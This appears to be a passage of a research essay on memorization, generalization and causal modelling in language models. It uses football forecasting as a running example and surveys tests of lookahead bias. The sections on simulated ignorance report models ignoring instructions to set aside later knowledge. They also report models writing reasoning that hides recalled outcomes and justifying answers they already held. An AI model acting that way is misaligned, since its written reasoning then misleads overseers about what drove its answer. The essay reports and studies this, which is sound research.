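Once a network had learned to copy, memorizing could do little more to reduce its loss, and memorization slowed dramatically. The same should happen with a match report whose headline names the winner, because a model that can copy the name from the headline gains little in the rest of the report from remembering it. Five mentions of Argentina in one report probably help a model memorize the winner much less than five separate reports do.

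Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters in other cases, as it did in Gu and colleagues' experiments, where biographies competed with web text. Nguyen and Reddy's network had nothing else to learn, so capacity was never scarce. A language model faces both constraints. Very uneven frequencies also help generalization. A network may never memorize the rarest items, so a general method can always reduce the loss on them.

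### Facts that fit a pattern and exceptions to it

Every answer in modular arithmetic follows the rule, but sports results only sometimes follow a pattern. An early experiment on mixtures of patterns and exceptions used BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained a single-layer version on more invented facts than it could store. It memorized frequent facts more easily than rare ones, and facts that fit a group, such as "sparrows can fly", more easily than exceptions, such as "penguins can dive".

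A model that stores only residuals would behave this way. In the invented data, each group of 250 entities had ten typical attributes for a given relation, while an exception could be any of 2,250 attributes, so specifying a typical attribute takes 3.3 bits and specifying an exception takes 11.1. But the model could also do better on typical facts without storing anything about individual entities. About half of the possible pairings of an entity with a typical attribute were in the data, so learning only the group's typical attributes would give a precision of around 50 percent.

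In another of the experiments, BERT learned a rule and memorized exceptions to it. It learned that relations such as "married" hold in both directions, but then reversed nearly every other relation too. When Kassner and colleagues added relations that never hold in both directions, BERT memorized those facts from the training data but recognized only 15 percent of new facts of the same kind as exceptions.

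This way of learning is a serious mistake for relations between people, but it would often be right for football, because most upsets don't reveal a new rule. A model that has memorized Saudi Arabia's win over Argentina at the 2022 World Cup should still predict that Argentina would win a rematch.

### Rules and random labels in the same data

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when a learner can do both. Each example consists of d random numbers, written x, and a label of +1 or −1. For a share 1 − ε of the examples, the label follows a rule with fixed hidden weights w:

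y = sign(w · x / √d)

For the remaining share ε, the label is the result of a coin toss. These are the facts. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts, and its success depends on two errors:

- **Memorization error** is the share of facts in the training data whose labels the trained model gets wrong.
- **Generalization error** is the share of new examples on which the model's answer differs from the rule.

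Random guessing gives a 50 percent error rate on both the rule and the facts. Farné and colleagues calculated the two error rates for very large numbers of examples and dimensions, and varied the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Weak regularization lets a model fit individual labels, and strong regularization makes it ignore them. No regularization strength gave a linear model low error on both the rule and the facts. A linear model that matched the rule perfectly would get half of the facts wrong.

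Kernel regression can do better. It gives every training example a weight, and predicts a label for a new input by adding up these weights, each multiplied by the similarity between the new input and that example. The kernel is the formula for similarity. In this theory, any of the kernels they studied behaves like

similarity = μ₁² × ρ + μ⋆² × ρ²

where ρ measures the overlap between two inputs. It is 1 for an input and itself, and close to 0 for two different random inputs.

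The term with ρ adds up to a linear model, which can learn the rule. The term with ρ² is negligible for any two different inputs, so it affects the prediction for a training example almost only through that example's own weight. With negligible regularization, the model fits every label, and the weight of each example must therefore be

(label − prediction of the linear part) / μ⋆²

In effect, the weight stores the linear part's error. A new input has no stored correction, so the linear part makes the prediction almost alone.

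Any kernel with μ⋆ above zero can recall all the facts in this way. How well it learns the rule at the same time depends on the ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆. If the linear part is too strong, the best generalization requires regularization that makes the model forget some facts. If it is too weak, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less accurately. When training minimizes squared error, there is one ratio at which the model recalls everything and generalizes as well as any kernel in the theory:

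μ₁ / μ⋆ = (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2)

With 10 percent facts, this ratio is about 1.03. At 2.2 examples per dimension, such a kernel gets every fact right and 20.8 percent of new examples wrong, compared with 20.1 percent for an ideal learner that knew how the data were generated. With hinge loss, another common training penalty, the best generalization requires giving up some recall.

Kernels fall further behind the ideal learner as the data grow. With squared error, their generalization error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, while the ideal learner's shrinks as one over the number of examples. A hundred times as much data eventually divides the kernel's error by ten and the ideal learner's by a hundred. Researchers don't yet know whether any network can match the ideal rate and still recall the facts.

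### Cats, dogs and randomly labeled cars

Farné and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs from CIFAR-10. The rule was that cats were labeled +1 and dogs −1. The facts were random labels given to cars, which made up 20 percent of the training images. Kernels showed much the same trade-off as in the theory.

They trained neural networks on 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars, then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with different strengths of regularization. In a network whose earlier layers had random, untrained parameters, the refitted layer that did best on new cats and dogs gave the wrong label for many of the cars. Training the earlier layers of a two-layer network improved both recall and generalization. In a four-layer network with a similar number of parameters, the refitted layer that did best on new images still gave the right label for every car.

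A network that learns its own features can thus avoid most of the conflict between the rule and the facts. But this may be easier with the photographs than with match results. The facts are all photographs of cars, which look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can handle them separately, whereas an upset looks just like an ordinary match until someone reports the score.

### Storing only the residual

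Because the facts are random labels, the experiments can't show directly whether a fact takes less space to store when there is a rule. But half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so the same data can be described as labels that follow the rule, except for a share ε/2 that are flipped. With 20 percent facts, 10 percent of labels are flipped. Each label then contains 1 bit without the rule and only 0.47 bits for someone who knows the rule, so a learner that stored only deviations from the rule would need less than half as much space.

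Farné and colleagues measured whether models recalled the facts, not how much capacity the facts took up. In their formula for kernel regression, the stored weights act as corrections to the rule, but the method keeps a weight for every training example, including those the rule already predicts well. The formula shows that a rule and a set of corrections can work together in one prediction, but not that a network with limited capacity would save space by combining them.

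Another task in the cellular automaton study came closer to testing this. Transformers read two five-letter strings and produced a 6-by-6 matrix that scores how well the strings match, followed by four random bits. The matrix follows an exact procedure, but the models could only memorize the random bits. With small training sets, the models fitted both at a similar pace. With larger sets, they fitted the matrices first, even though these were much longer, and the random bits took more time as the number of examples grew.

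These models used a rule for the part of each example that had one, and memorized the rest. So and colleagues also found that, early in learning, accuracy on the training matrices was roughly the sum of accuracy on new matrices and accuracy on the random bits. The rule and memorization therefore seem to have contributed to accuracy at the same time.

In a match report, however, the winner's name depends on both pattern and chance, so a model that stores only the residual has to combine a forecast with a stored correction to predict a single word. Transformers could do this because they add up their layers' outputs before calculating probabilities. One layer could forecast the result and raise the probability of the stronger team's name, and another could recall the match and add just enough to reverse the forecast if that team lost.

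## Statistical shortcuts and causal models

A layer that raises the probability of the stronger team's name could rely only on which club has won more often. A process model that uses such regularities without representing causes is a statistical shortcut. A causal model represents what causes what, so it can also predict the effect of changing the circumstances, such as playing the match in an empty stadium.

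### From base rates to simulated matches

The simplest way to predict a match is to use fixed probabilities. In the 7,220 Serie A matches that Pitcan collected, the home team won 44.1 percent, the away team won 29.8 percent and the rest were draws. Giving all three results equal chances leaves 1.585 bits of uncertainty per match. Knowing how common draws are lowers this to 1.568 bits, and knowing which team is at home lowers it to 1.548, so home advantage accounts for only about 0.02 bits. Home advantage has also shrunk, with the home win rate falling from 47.5 percent in 2007–13 to 40.2 percent in 2023–26. A predictor based only on the old average can't explain this decline.

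Team ratings save much more. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each team a number of points. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a team with d more points than its opponent has

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The home team usually gets a few extra points in this calculation. After the match, each rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score:

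new rating = old rating + k × (actual score − expected score)

*Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) uses the example of Spain, with 2,123 points, playing Morocco, with 1,923, on neutral ground. Spain's expected score is 0.76. If the match ends in a draw and k is 20, Spain loses about 5 points and Morocco gains about 5. An expected score doesn't distinguish a likely draw from an even chance of a win or a loss, so forecasters need another formula to get the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football* (Hvattum and Arntzen, 2010) used a regression for this step.

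A rating reflects how well a team has done but not why. If a club sells its best striker, its rating stays the same until its results get worse. The market value of a squad depends more directly on who plays for the club, but it is little better as a predictor. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (Csurilla and Csató, 2026) compared preseason Elo ratings with squad values from the website Transfermarkt. On 600 matches not used to fit the models, the two were almost equally accurate, and combining them helped only modestly. The difference between two teams' Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between their squad values, so past results already contained most of the information in the squad values.

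A goal-scoring model predicts the score as well as the winner. Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, developed the standard version, and Pitcan's ratings model is of this type. It combines the clubs' attack and defense ratings with home advantage, h:

expected home goals = exp(h + home attack − away defense)

expected away goals = exp(away attack − home defense)

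Recent matches get more weight in fitting the ratings. In Pitcan's version, a match played 347 days ago has half the weight of one played today. The model then represents each team's goals with a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate. With 1.5 expected goals for the home team and 1.2 for the away team, it gives a 44 percent chance of a home win, 25 percent of a draw and 30 percent of an away win.

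Real matches end 0–0 or 1–1 a little more often than this, so Dixon and Coles's model raises the probability of those scores and lowers that of 1–0 and 0–1. With the correction that Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated, the chance of a draw in the example rises by 1.5 percentage points. If the corrected figures are right, the correction saves about 0.0008 bits per result.

Shelopugin and Sirotkin found that their rating system predicted results about as accurately as several goal-scoring models, although plain Elo was clearly worse. They also tested a model in which a team's scoring rate changes with the score. A team that is one goal ahead scores less than usual, and its opponent scores more. With a three-goal lead, the effect reverses. This may be partly because teams often fall three goals behind due to a problem, such as a red card, that continues to hurt them. A statistical shortcut can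 use this pattern to predict later goals whether the lead or the red card causes them, but a causal model would have to separate the two effects.

The most detailed option is to simulate the players and their tactics. Some forecasters have moved toward this by rating individual players. *Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings* (Arntzen and Hvattum, 2021) compared such ratings with Elo. According to Csurilla and Csató, the two did about equally well alone, and using both improved the forecasts. But extra detail has generally brought small gains. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) found that adding more factors to an Elo-type model of football did not significantly improve its predictions.

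### Where compression stops

The table gives the break-even point for each addition to the predictor, counting every match once. The description lengths are rough assumptions. The figure for ratings includes the rule for calculating them and uses the saving from Pitcan's goal-scoring model. The figure for players and tactics generously assumes that a simulation would predict as well as the bookmakers, whose odds saved another 0.034 bits per match in Serie A.

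| Addition | Assumed extra description | Extra bits saved per match | Matches needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home advantage | 20 bits | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Team ratings | 500 bits | 0.14 | 3,600 |
| Correction for low scores | 50 bits | 0.0008 | 62,500 |
| Players and tactics | 1,000,000 bits | 0.034 | 29 million |

Shelopugin and Sirotkin's dataset has 1.2 million matches, which is plenty for ratings but far too few for the simulation. The shortest description of the results alone therefore contains almost nothing about why teams win. In football, a crude summary of past results provides most of the possible compression, whereas in modular arithmetic networks can grok an exact rule that removes all the uncertainty. For a language model, knowledge of players could still be worth the added description length because it helps predict sentences about line-ups, injuries and tactics.

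### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planets are a cleaner test of whether prediction leads to causes, because physicists know what moves them. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse, which is enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

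where G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits. In this case, Kepler's ellipses are the statistical shortcut and Newton's law is the causal model.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, 20 billion in total. Their 109-million-parameter transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had stayed still, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

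The researchers then trained the model further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they trained it on forces from about 9,000 systems and used a search program to find a formula that fitted its predictions for other systems. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

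A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, since light and heavy planets move in nearly the same way around a much heavier sun. To address this possible objection, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it produced another wrong formula.

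Similarly, models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello predicted legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. One model had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but when the researchers trained it further to output the positions of the pieces, it often got some of them wrong in ways that left the same moves legal.

A smaller 2025 test of language models is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and most of their estimates of the other forces were poor. The models may have learned Newton's law but failed to apply it because the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces.

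*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the transformer's failure to the 7,000 bins. Tokens for neighboring bins start out unrelated, so the model has to learn which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues found that Vafa and colleagues' trained model still had a distorted internal map of space, with an R² of 0.86. A model can't calculate the force without reliable distances, so they trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to teach the models to cope with small errors.

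They then used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal numbers, to check which physical quantities it represented. The result depended on how many past positions the transformer could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The transformers given more past positions also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points.

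The probes show that the two-position transformer represents the force, but they don't show that it would use the force in a new task, which Vafa and colleagues' test required. The reply still helps explain why a model can predict well without learning a causal model. The transformer formed a precise representation of the force only when the researchers withheld the information that made the shortcut more accurate. A language model predicting a football result usually has such information, because the text before the result often mentions league positions and recent form.

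### What robustness requires

Shortcuts tend to fail when circumstances change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with enough changes must have learned a causal model. Their agent observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the difference between the best expected payoff it could have achieved and the one it did achieve. The main assumptions are:

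- **The decision doesn't affect the environment.** Forecasts of a match normally meet this condition.
- **The best decision depends on the environment.** If one decision were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything.
- **Regret stays low under every local intervention.** A local intervention sets or shifts a variable without looking at any of the others, such as removing the spectators whatever the teams or the weather. The agent must cope with such changes to every variable that matters, including ones it can't observe, and with random mixtures of them.
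- **The agent knows which intervention took place.** This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must also have learned a causal model.

If an agent's regret is zero, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its payoff, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

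The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster has to name the likelier winner of a match that can't end in a draw. The home team wins 60 percent of the time with its star striker and 30 percent without. If the striker misses the match with probability q, the home team's chance is 0.6 − 0.3 × q, so a good forecaster switches to the away team when q passes one third. If the home team won 40 percent without the striker, the forecaster would switch at one half. Someone who knew the 60 percent figure could therefore work out how much the striker matters from the value of q at which the forecaster switches.

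Training on text gives a language model some practice at predicting the effects of interventions. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's dataset includes 21,549 club matches played without spectators, mostly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. To forecast those matches well, a model would need to estimate how much of home advantage comes from the crowd. A model can also learn about some causes from the many explicit causal statements and the reports of experiments in its training text.

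But this is far from low regret under every intervention. Many circumstances in football rarely vary independently. A strong club often fields weaker players when a match matters little, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the players from that of motivation. Training also reduces the average loss on existing text, and large errors on unusual matches barely raise that average. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. For example, records showing that teams with red cards tend to lose don't show how much of the pattern arises because losing teams commit more fouls.

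The theorem also explains less about how causal knowledge arises than its title may suggest. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming" that the agent already has a causal model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gets a similar result from low average rather than maximum regret, but finds that goals concerned only with the next step don't require an accurate model of the world. Predicting one token at a time resembles such a goal. So the theorem gives good reason to expect causal knowledge in a model that handles many unfamiliar changes well, but not in one that merely has a low loss on text.

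### Rules that take too long to run

A causal model can also be short enough to store but take too long to use. Description length doesn't measure running time. A language model predicts each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, so the amount of computation is limited no matter how difficult the token is.

Yudkowsky's list of numbers and their prime factors provides a simple case. One famous entry would be

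2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented these factors in 1903, and many texts have repeated them since. A program that divides the number by 3, 5, 7 and so on fits in a few hundred bits, but it needs about 97 million divisions to find the smaller factor. Faster general methods still take thousands of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Yudkowsky estimated that GPT-4 can perform around 200 successive steps per token. A model can instead store the smaller factor in 28 bits and produce it immediately.

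A single forward pass can neither recall nor compute the factors of a product of two large primes that no training text has factored. A model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning, since each new token takes another forward pass, or by running a program. But when a pretraining text lists only a number and its factors, the model has to predict the factors without any written working.

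Simulating a football match thousands of times would run into the same limit, whereas comparing two ratings takes only a few operations. So even if a detailed simulation would give better forecasts, a model may do better to store a summary of the results the simulation would produce, such as each club's strength.

### What is left to predict after the result

A language model that remembers who won a match must still predict most of the match report. In the goal-scoring example, with 1.5 and 1.2 expected goals, the exact score contains about 4.3 bits of information, and the result accounts for only 1.5 of them. The report may also say who scored, when and why. These details usually appear in fewer texts than the result does, so the model is less likely to have memorized them. A process model can therefore help it predict a report of a famous match even if it has memorized the winner.

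When a report gives the result first, the model has to infer the events from it:

P(events | result) is proportional to P(events) × P(result | events)

Suppose a team has a player sent off in one match out of 20, and a red card makes a five-goal defeat six times as likely. After the headline "5–0", the probability that the losing team had a player sent off rises from 5 to 24 percent.

Here is an invented report of a match between two invented clubs:

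> Northwick 3–1 Eastmere. Northwick came from behind to win on Saturday. Dunn put Eastmere ahead in the 12th minute, but Price equalized before half-time. Okoro gave Northwick the lead in the 68th minute, and Price scored his second in stoppage time as Eastmere pushed forward.

Suppose that a model has read about both clubs but not about this match. Three kinds of knowledge could help it predict the report:

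| Words to predict | Recall | Arithmetic consistency | Knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "came from behind" | | Eastmere scored, so it could have led | Winning teams sometimes concede first |
| "Dunn" | Dunn plays for Eastmere | | Forwards score most goals |
| "12th minute" | | Three more goals have to follow | The first of four goals usually comes early |
| "equalized" | | A Northwick goal makes it 1–1 | |
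| "his second" | | Price has already scored once | |
| "stoppage time" | | The goal comes after the 68th minute | Matches continue past 90 minutes |
| "as Eastmere pushed forward" | | Eastmere was losing 2–1 | Losing teams take more risks late on |

If the teams' scoring rates stay constant, Eastmere's only goal is equally likely to have been the first, second, third or fourth, so the order of the goals contains 2 bits of information. The words "came from behind" imply that Eastmere led at some point, so its goal must have been the first. A model that tracks the score can then predict "equalized" without any information about how teams play.

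Knowledge of the game helps less with the exact times of goals. The minute of a goal contains about 6.5 bits if all 90 minutes are equally likely. Knowing that it was the first of four goals reduces this to about 5.6 bits, and even a very good model of football couldn't remove much more.

Explanations are easier to predict, partly because reporters write them after they know the result. When a team takes 20 shots, a reporter may praise its relentless pressure if it wins or blame its wasteful finishing if it loses. A model can learn to predict these phrases from what reporters usually write about winners and losers, without knowing why the team won or lost.

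## Tests that separate recall from forecasting

Recall and a good forecast can produce the same answer, so researchers control what the model could have learned from its training text, usually by testing it on events that happened after that text ends or that nobody could have foreseen. They can also trace an answer to the training documents that contributed to it, or remove some of the model's parameters and see which answers it still gives.

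### Before and after the cutoff

The basic test compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that researchers testing human forecasters have to wait for the events to happen, which can take years, while a model can be tested on events that have already happened, as long as they came after its cutoff. A model with a January 2025 cutoff still has to forecast the events of June 2025 when someone asks about them in June 2026, and the researcher can check the answer at once. The model can't have free access to the internet, or it could look up the result.

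A model that does much better on the earlier events is probably recalling some of their outcomes, but the later events may have been harder to predict. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) point out in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* that if the later events were easier, a model could score equally well on both sets even though it recalled many of the earlier outcomes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, controlled for difficulty in several ways. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Of these, 201 were settled before every model's cutoff and 276 after all the cutoffs. They graded the answers by Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result, so lower is better. A model that gives an event 80 percent scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores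 0.25.

The first control was a human baseline. Li and colleagues scored the predictions Metaculus users made in the first two weeks after each question opened.

| Questions | Human forecasters | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome before every model's cutoff | 0.232 | 0.11 |
| Outcome after every model's cutoff | 0.243 | 0.24 |

People found the two sets about equally hard, but the models did far better on the earlier one. On the later set, the models barely beat a constant forecast of 50 percent.

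The second control compared two models on the same questions about the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training text ends in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ends around the end of that year.

| Questions | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last three months of 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| After both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

A forecaster who gave every correct answer a probability of about 55 percent would score 0.204, and one who gave about 63 percent would score 0.136. DeepSeek-V3.2 forecast slightly worse than GPT-5.1 when neither model could have read the outcome, so greater ability can't explain its lead on the late-2024 questions. Each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

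The division between earlier and later questions seems imperfect. Li and colleagues count a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon as coming after the cutoffs, although the ceasefire began in November 2024, before the stated cutoffs of four of the models. Such mistakes would make the gap look smaller than it is, so they don't weaken the conclusion.

A cutoff comparison shows that recall raises a model's average score, but not which answers the model recalled. It also can't show that the model has no process model for events before the cutoff. A model that remembers who won the 2022 World Cup final might have made a sensible forecast if it had never read the result.

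### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

New models have recent training cutoffs, which leaves few later events to test them on. Some researchers have therefore asked models to forecast older events while ignoring everything after a certain date. Li and colleagues call this simulated ignorance. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date that preceded the outcome of every question.

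The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap between the models' better performance on the earlier questions and their performance on the later ones. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars get so much coverage that models memorize their outcomes more strongly.

Sometimes the models plainly disregarded the instruction. Asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the votes by which Turkey and Hungary had approved a new member, and answered yes with 100 percent confidence. For a similar question about June 2025, whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration, it had no outcome to recall. It estimated that about one country signed per month and used the Poisson formula to calculate the chance of at least one signature:

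1 − e^(−1) = 63 percent

Its final answer was 67 percent, and no country signed. The forecast was reasonable, even though it scored much worse than the recalled answer.

Poor results under such an instruction are ambiguous, since a model may never have stored the outcome. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore first asked each model for the outcome without any restriction and kept only the questions it could answer. One of their datasets covers about 300 disasters, elections, sports results and other events from 2007 to 2022. Two people had already removed events that were predictable in advance. The models had to give the exact date of an event while pretending it was still a week, a month or a year away. A model that used only earlier information would have declined to answer. Models still used later information under every style of prompt that Liu and colleagues tried, including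 explicit instructions and a request to check their own answers.

### Immediate answers and step-by-step answers

Li and colleagues also compared immediate answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning, as Christiano had proposed. When they gave no instruction about dates, reasoning made the models worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones.

They explain this by two ways a model can reach an answer. A model that answers immediately can use a stored link between the event and its outcome. If it reasons first, it writes about base rates and recent developments instead, which can make it miss an answer it would have recalled correctly. When it has never read about the event, it has no stored answer to lose, so reasoning only helps.

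The same pattern could arise if reasoning only made the models more cautious. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a 95 percent probability when it answers immediately and 80 percent after reasoning. If it is always right about earlier events, caution worsens its Brier score on them from 0.0025 to 0.04. If it is right about later events only half the time, caution improves its score on them from 0.45 to 0.34. The model would still need to have stored the earlier outcomes, but it wouldn't need a separate route for forecasting. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by checking whether reasoning changes the model's preferred answer or only its confidence.

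Reasoning made little difference to either set of questions when models were told to ignore later knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that this instruction had already disrupted direct recall. But about half of the gap remained, so the stored outcomes must still have influenced the answers somehow.

That influence rarely showed in the written reasoning. Under the instruction, more than 98 percent of the reasoning did not refer to anything after the pretended date. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the probability that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning described ceasefires within a year as rare and gave 10 to 20 percent as a starting point, but its final answer was 4 percent. The lower estimate may have come from recalled information that there had been no ceasefire, or from an assessment that this war was less likely than most to end soon,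 and the text doesn't show which.

Models trained specifically to reason had slightly cleaner reasoning but a larger gap (0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others). Li and colleagues suspect that this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so models learn to justify an answer they already have. They didn't test this explanation, and the reasoning models may instead have memorized more outcomes.

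### Elections that nobody could have called

Sarkar and Vafa avoid the problem of difficulty by choosing events that no forecaster could predict. They divide an outcome Y into two parts:

Y = μ(X) + ε

Here μ(X) is the best possible forecast from the information X available before the event, and ε is what even a perfect process model would leave unexplained. No forecast based only on earlier information can be correlated with ε, so if a model's predictions are correlated with it, the model must have information from after the event.

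The results of very close elections are almost entirely unpredictable. Sarkar and Vafa collected biographies of the top two candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They gave each pair of biographies to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and told it to pick the winner using only information from before election day. Even in races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, it was right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

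A good forecaster would do much worse on such races, even though many of them have a favorite. Suppose that forecasters expect a candidate to win by three points, and that their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six points. If the race ends with a margin of m points either way, the odds that the favorite won are

exp(2 × 3 × m / 6²) to 1

The favorite therefore wins 52 percent of races decided by half a point and 58 percent of those decided by two points. Llama 2's accuracy was well above both figures.

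Few House races are that close, so the exact accuracy is uncertain. The test also requires biographies that don't give away the result. A biography updated after the election might mention the candidate's time in Congress, and the model could then infer the winner without remembering the result.

In another test, Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 excerpts from 1,000 calls between companies and investors in late 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. It mentioned "COVID-19" in 12.2 percent of its answers, a sign of recall because the term didn't exist at the time of the calls. When they told it to consider only information up to the date of the call, it still mentioned the term in 6.8 percent.

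Sarkar and Vafa emphasize that correctly predicting something unpredictable shows that a model has later information, but failing to do so doesn't show that it lacks such information. Their tests also can't measure how well a model forecasts partly predictable events, such as most football matches.

### Recalled figures and hidden names

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o for past economic figures. The model's training text ends in October 2023, and they usually gave it only the name of a figure and a date.

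| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 stock index, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500, given the two previous days' levels, average error | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Same, share with the right direction of change | 81% | 54% |
| Year of a day's front-page headlines, share correct | 98% | 29% |

The third and fourth rows show that the choice of measure matters. A stock index rarely moves far in a day, so anyone who knows yesterday's level can guess today's to within about half a percent. The average error is therefore nearly the same whether or not the model could have read the answer. Whether the index rose or fell is much harder to guess, so recall has an obvious effect on that measure. Similarly, a test on football upsets would distinguish recall from a good set of ratings much better than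 a test that counts how often a model picks the stronger team.

Recall was better for the things people write about most. GPT-4o's average error on share prices from the decade before the cutoff was 3 percent for the largest companies and 15 percent for the smallest. This fits the evidence that models mostly store facts that appear often in their training text.

Researchers often hide names and dates to prevent recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed company names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of investor calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66 percent of calls by large companies generally, and in 31 percent of calls by small companies. Sarkar and Vafa had found that GPT-4 could name the company in 70 percent of call excerpts after they removed the company's name, and in 61 percent after they also removed its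 products' names.

Short texts contain fewer identifying clues. GPT-4o identified even the largest companies from a single anonymous headline only 7.5 percent of the time, though this was about five times the rate of random guessing. A match report contains many clues even without names. For example, an account of a 3–3 final in which a player on the losing side scored a hat-trick would be enough to identify the 2022 World Cup final.

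Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, GPT-4o still answered correctly for 98 percent of later quarters when asked whether US economic growth had been above 2.5 percent. When they repeated the instruction in the question, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and got 69 percent of the rest right.

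### Why a failed test doesn't prove ignorance

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy does not show that repeating the instruction partly worked. Researchers want to know how a model would have answered if its training had stopped at the earlier date, but they can only observe a model that was also trained on later data. They cannot tell from its answers alone whether a correct forecast came from skill or recall, or whether a wrong one was a real attempt to forecast without the later information or an imitation of a poorly informed forecaster.

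They also conclude that any test of memorization gives only a lower limit on what a model has memorized. A model that gives the right figure has stored it, but one that doesn't might still produce it in response to another question. For example, GPT-4o's average error on Apple's share price was 36 percent without any context, but fell to 6 percent when they supplied the previous two months' prices.

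The general point is sound, but the Apple example supports it less than it seems to, because last month's price is already a good guess at this month's. Given two earlier prices, GPT-4o correctly predicted the direction of change for randomly chosen companies about three-quarters of the time, both before and after the cutoff. Recall can't explain its success after the cutoff, so some of the improvement for Apple probably came from the supplied prices.

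Lopez-Lira and colleagues' argument concerns only a model's answers about the period it has read about, so researchers can still measure forecasting ability using later data. Performance after the cutoff is direct evidence, provided there is enough of it. Many of their own tests had only 17 months of data after the cutoff. With so few months, an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so a model that forecasts fairly well could easily look like one that guesses. They recommend using data from after the cutoff as the main test rather than as a brief check on earlier results. Another solution is to train models only on text from before a chosen date.

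### Asking with only a name and a date

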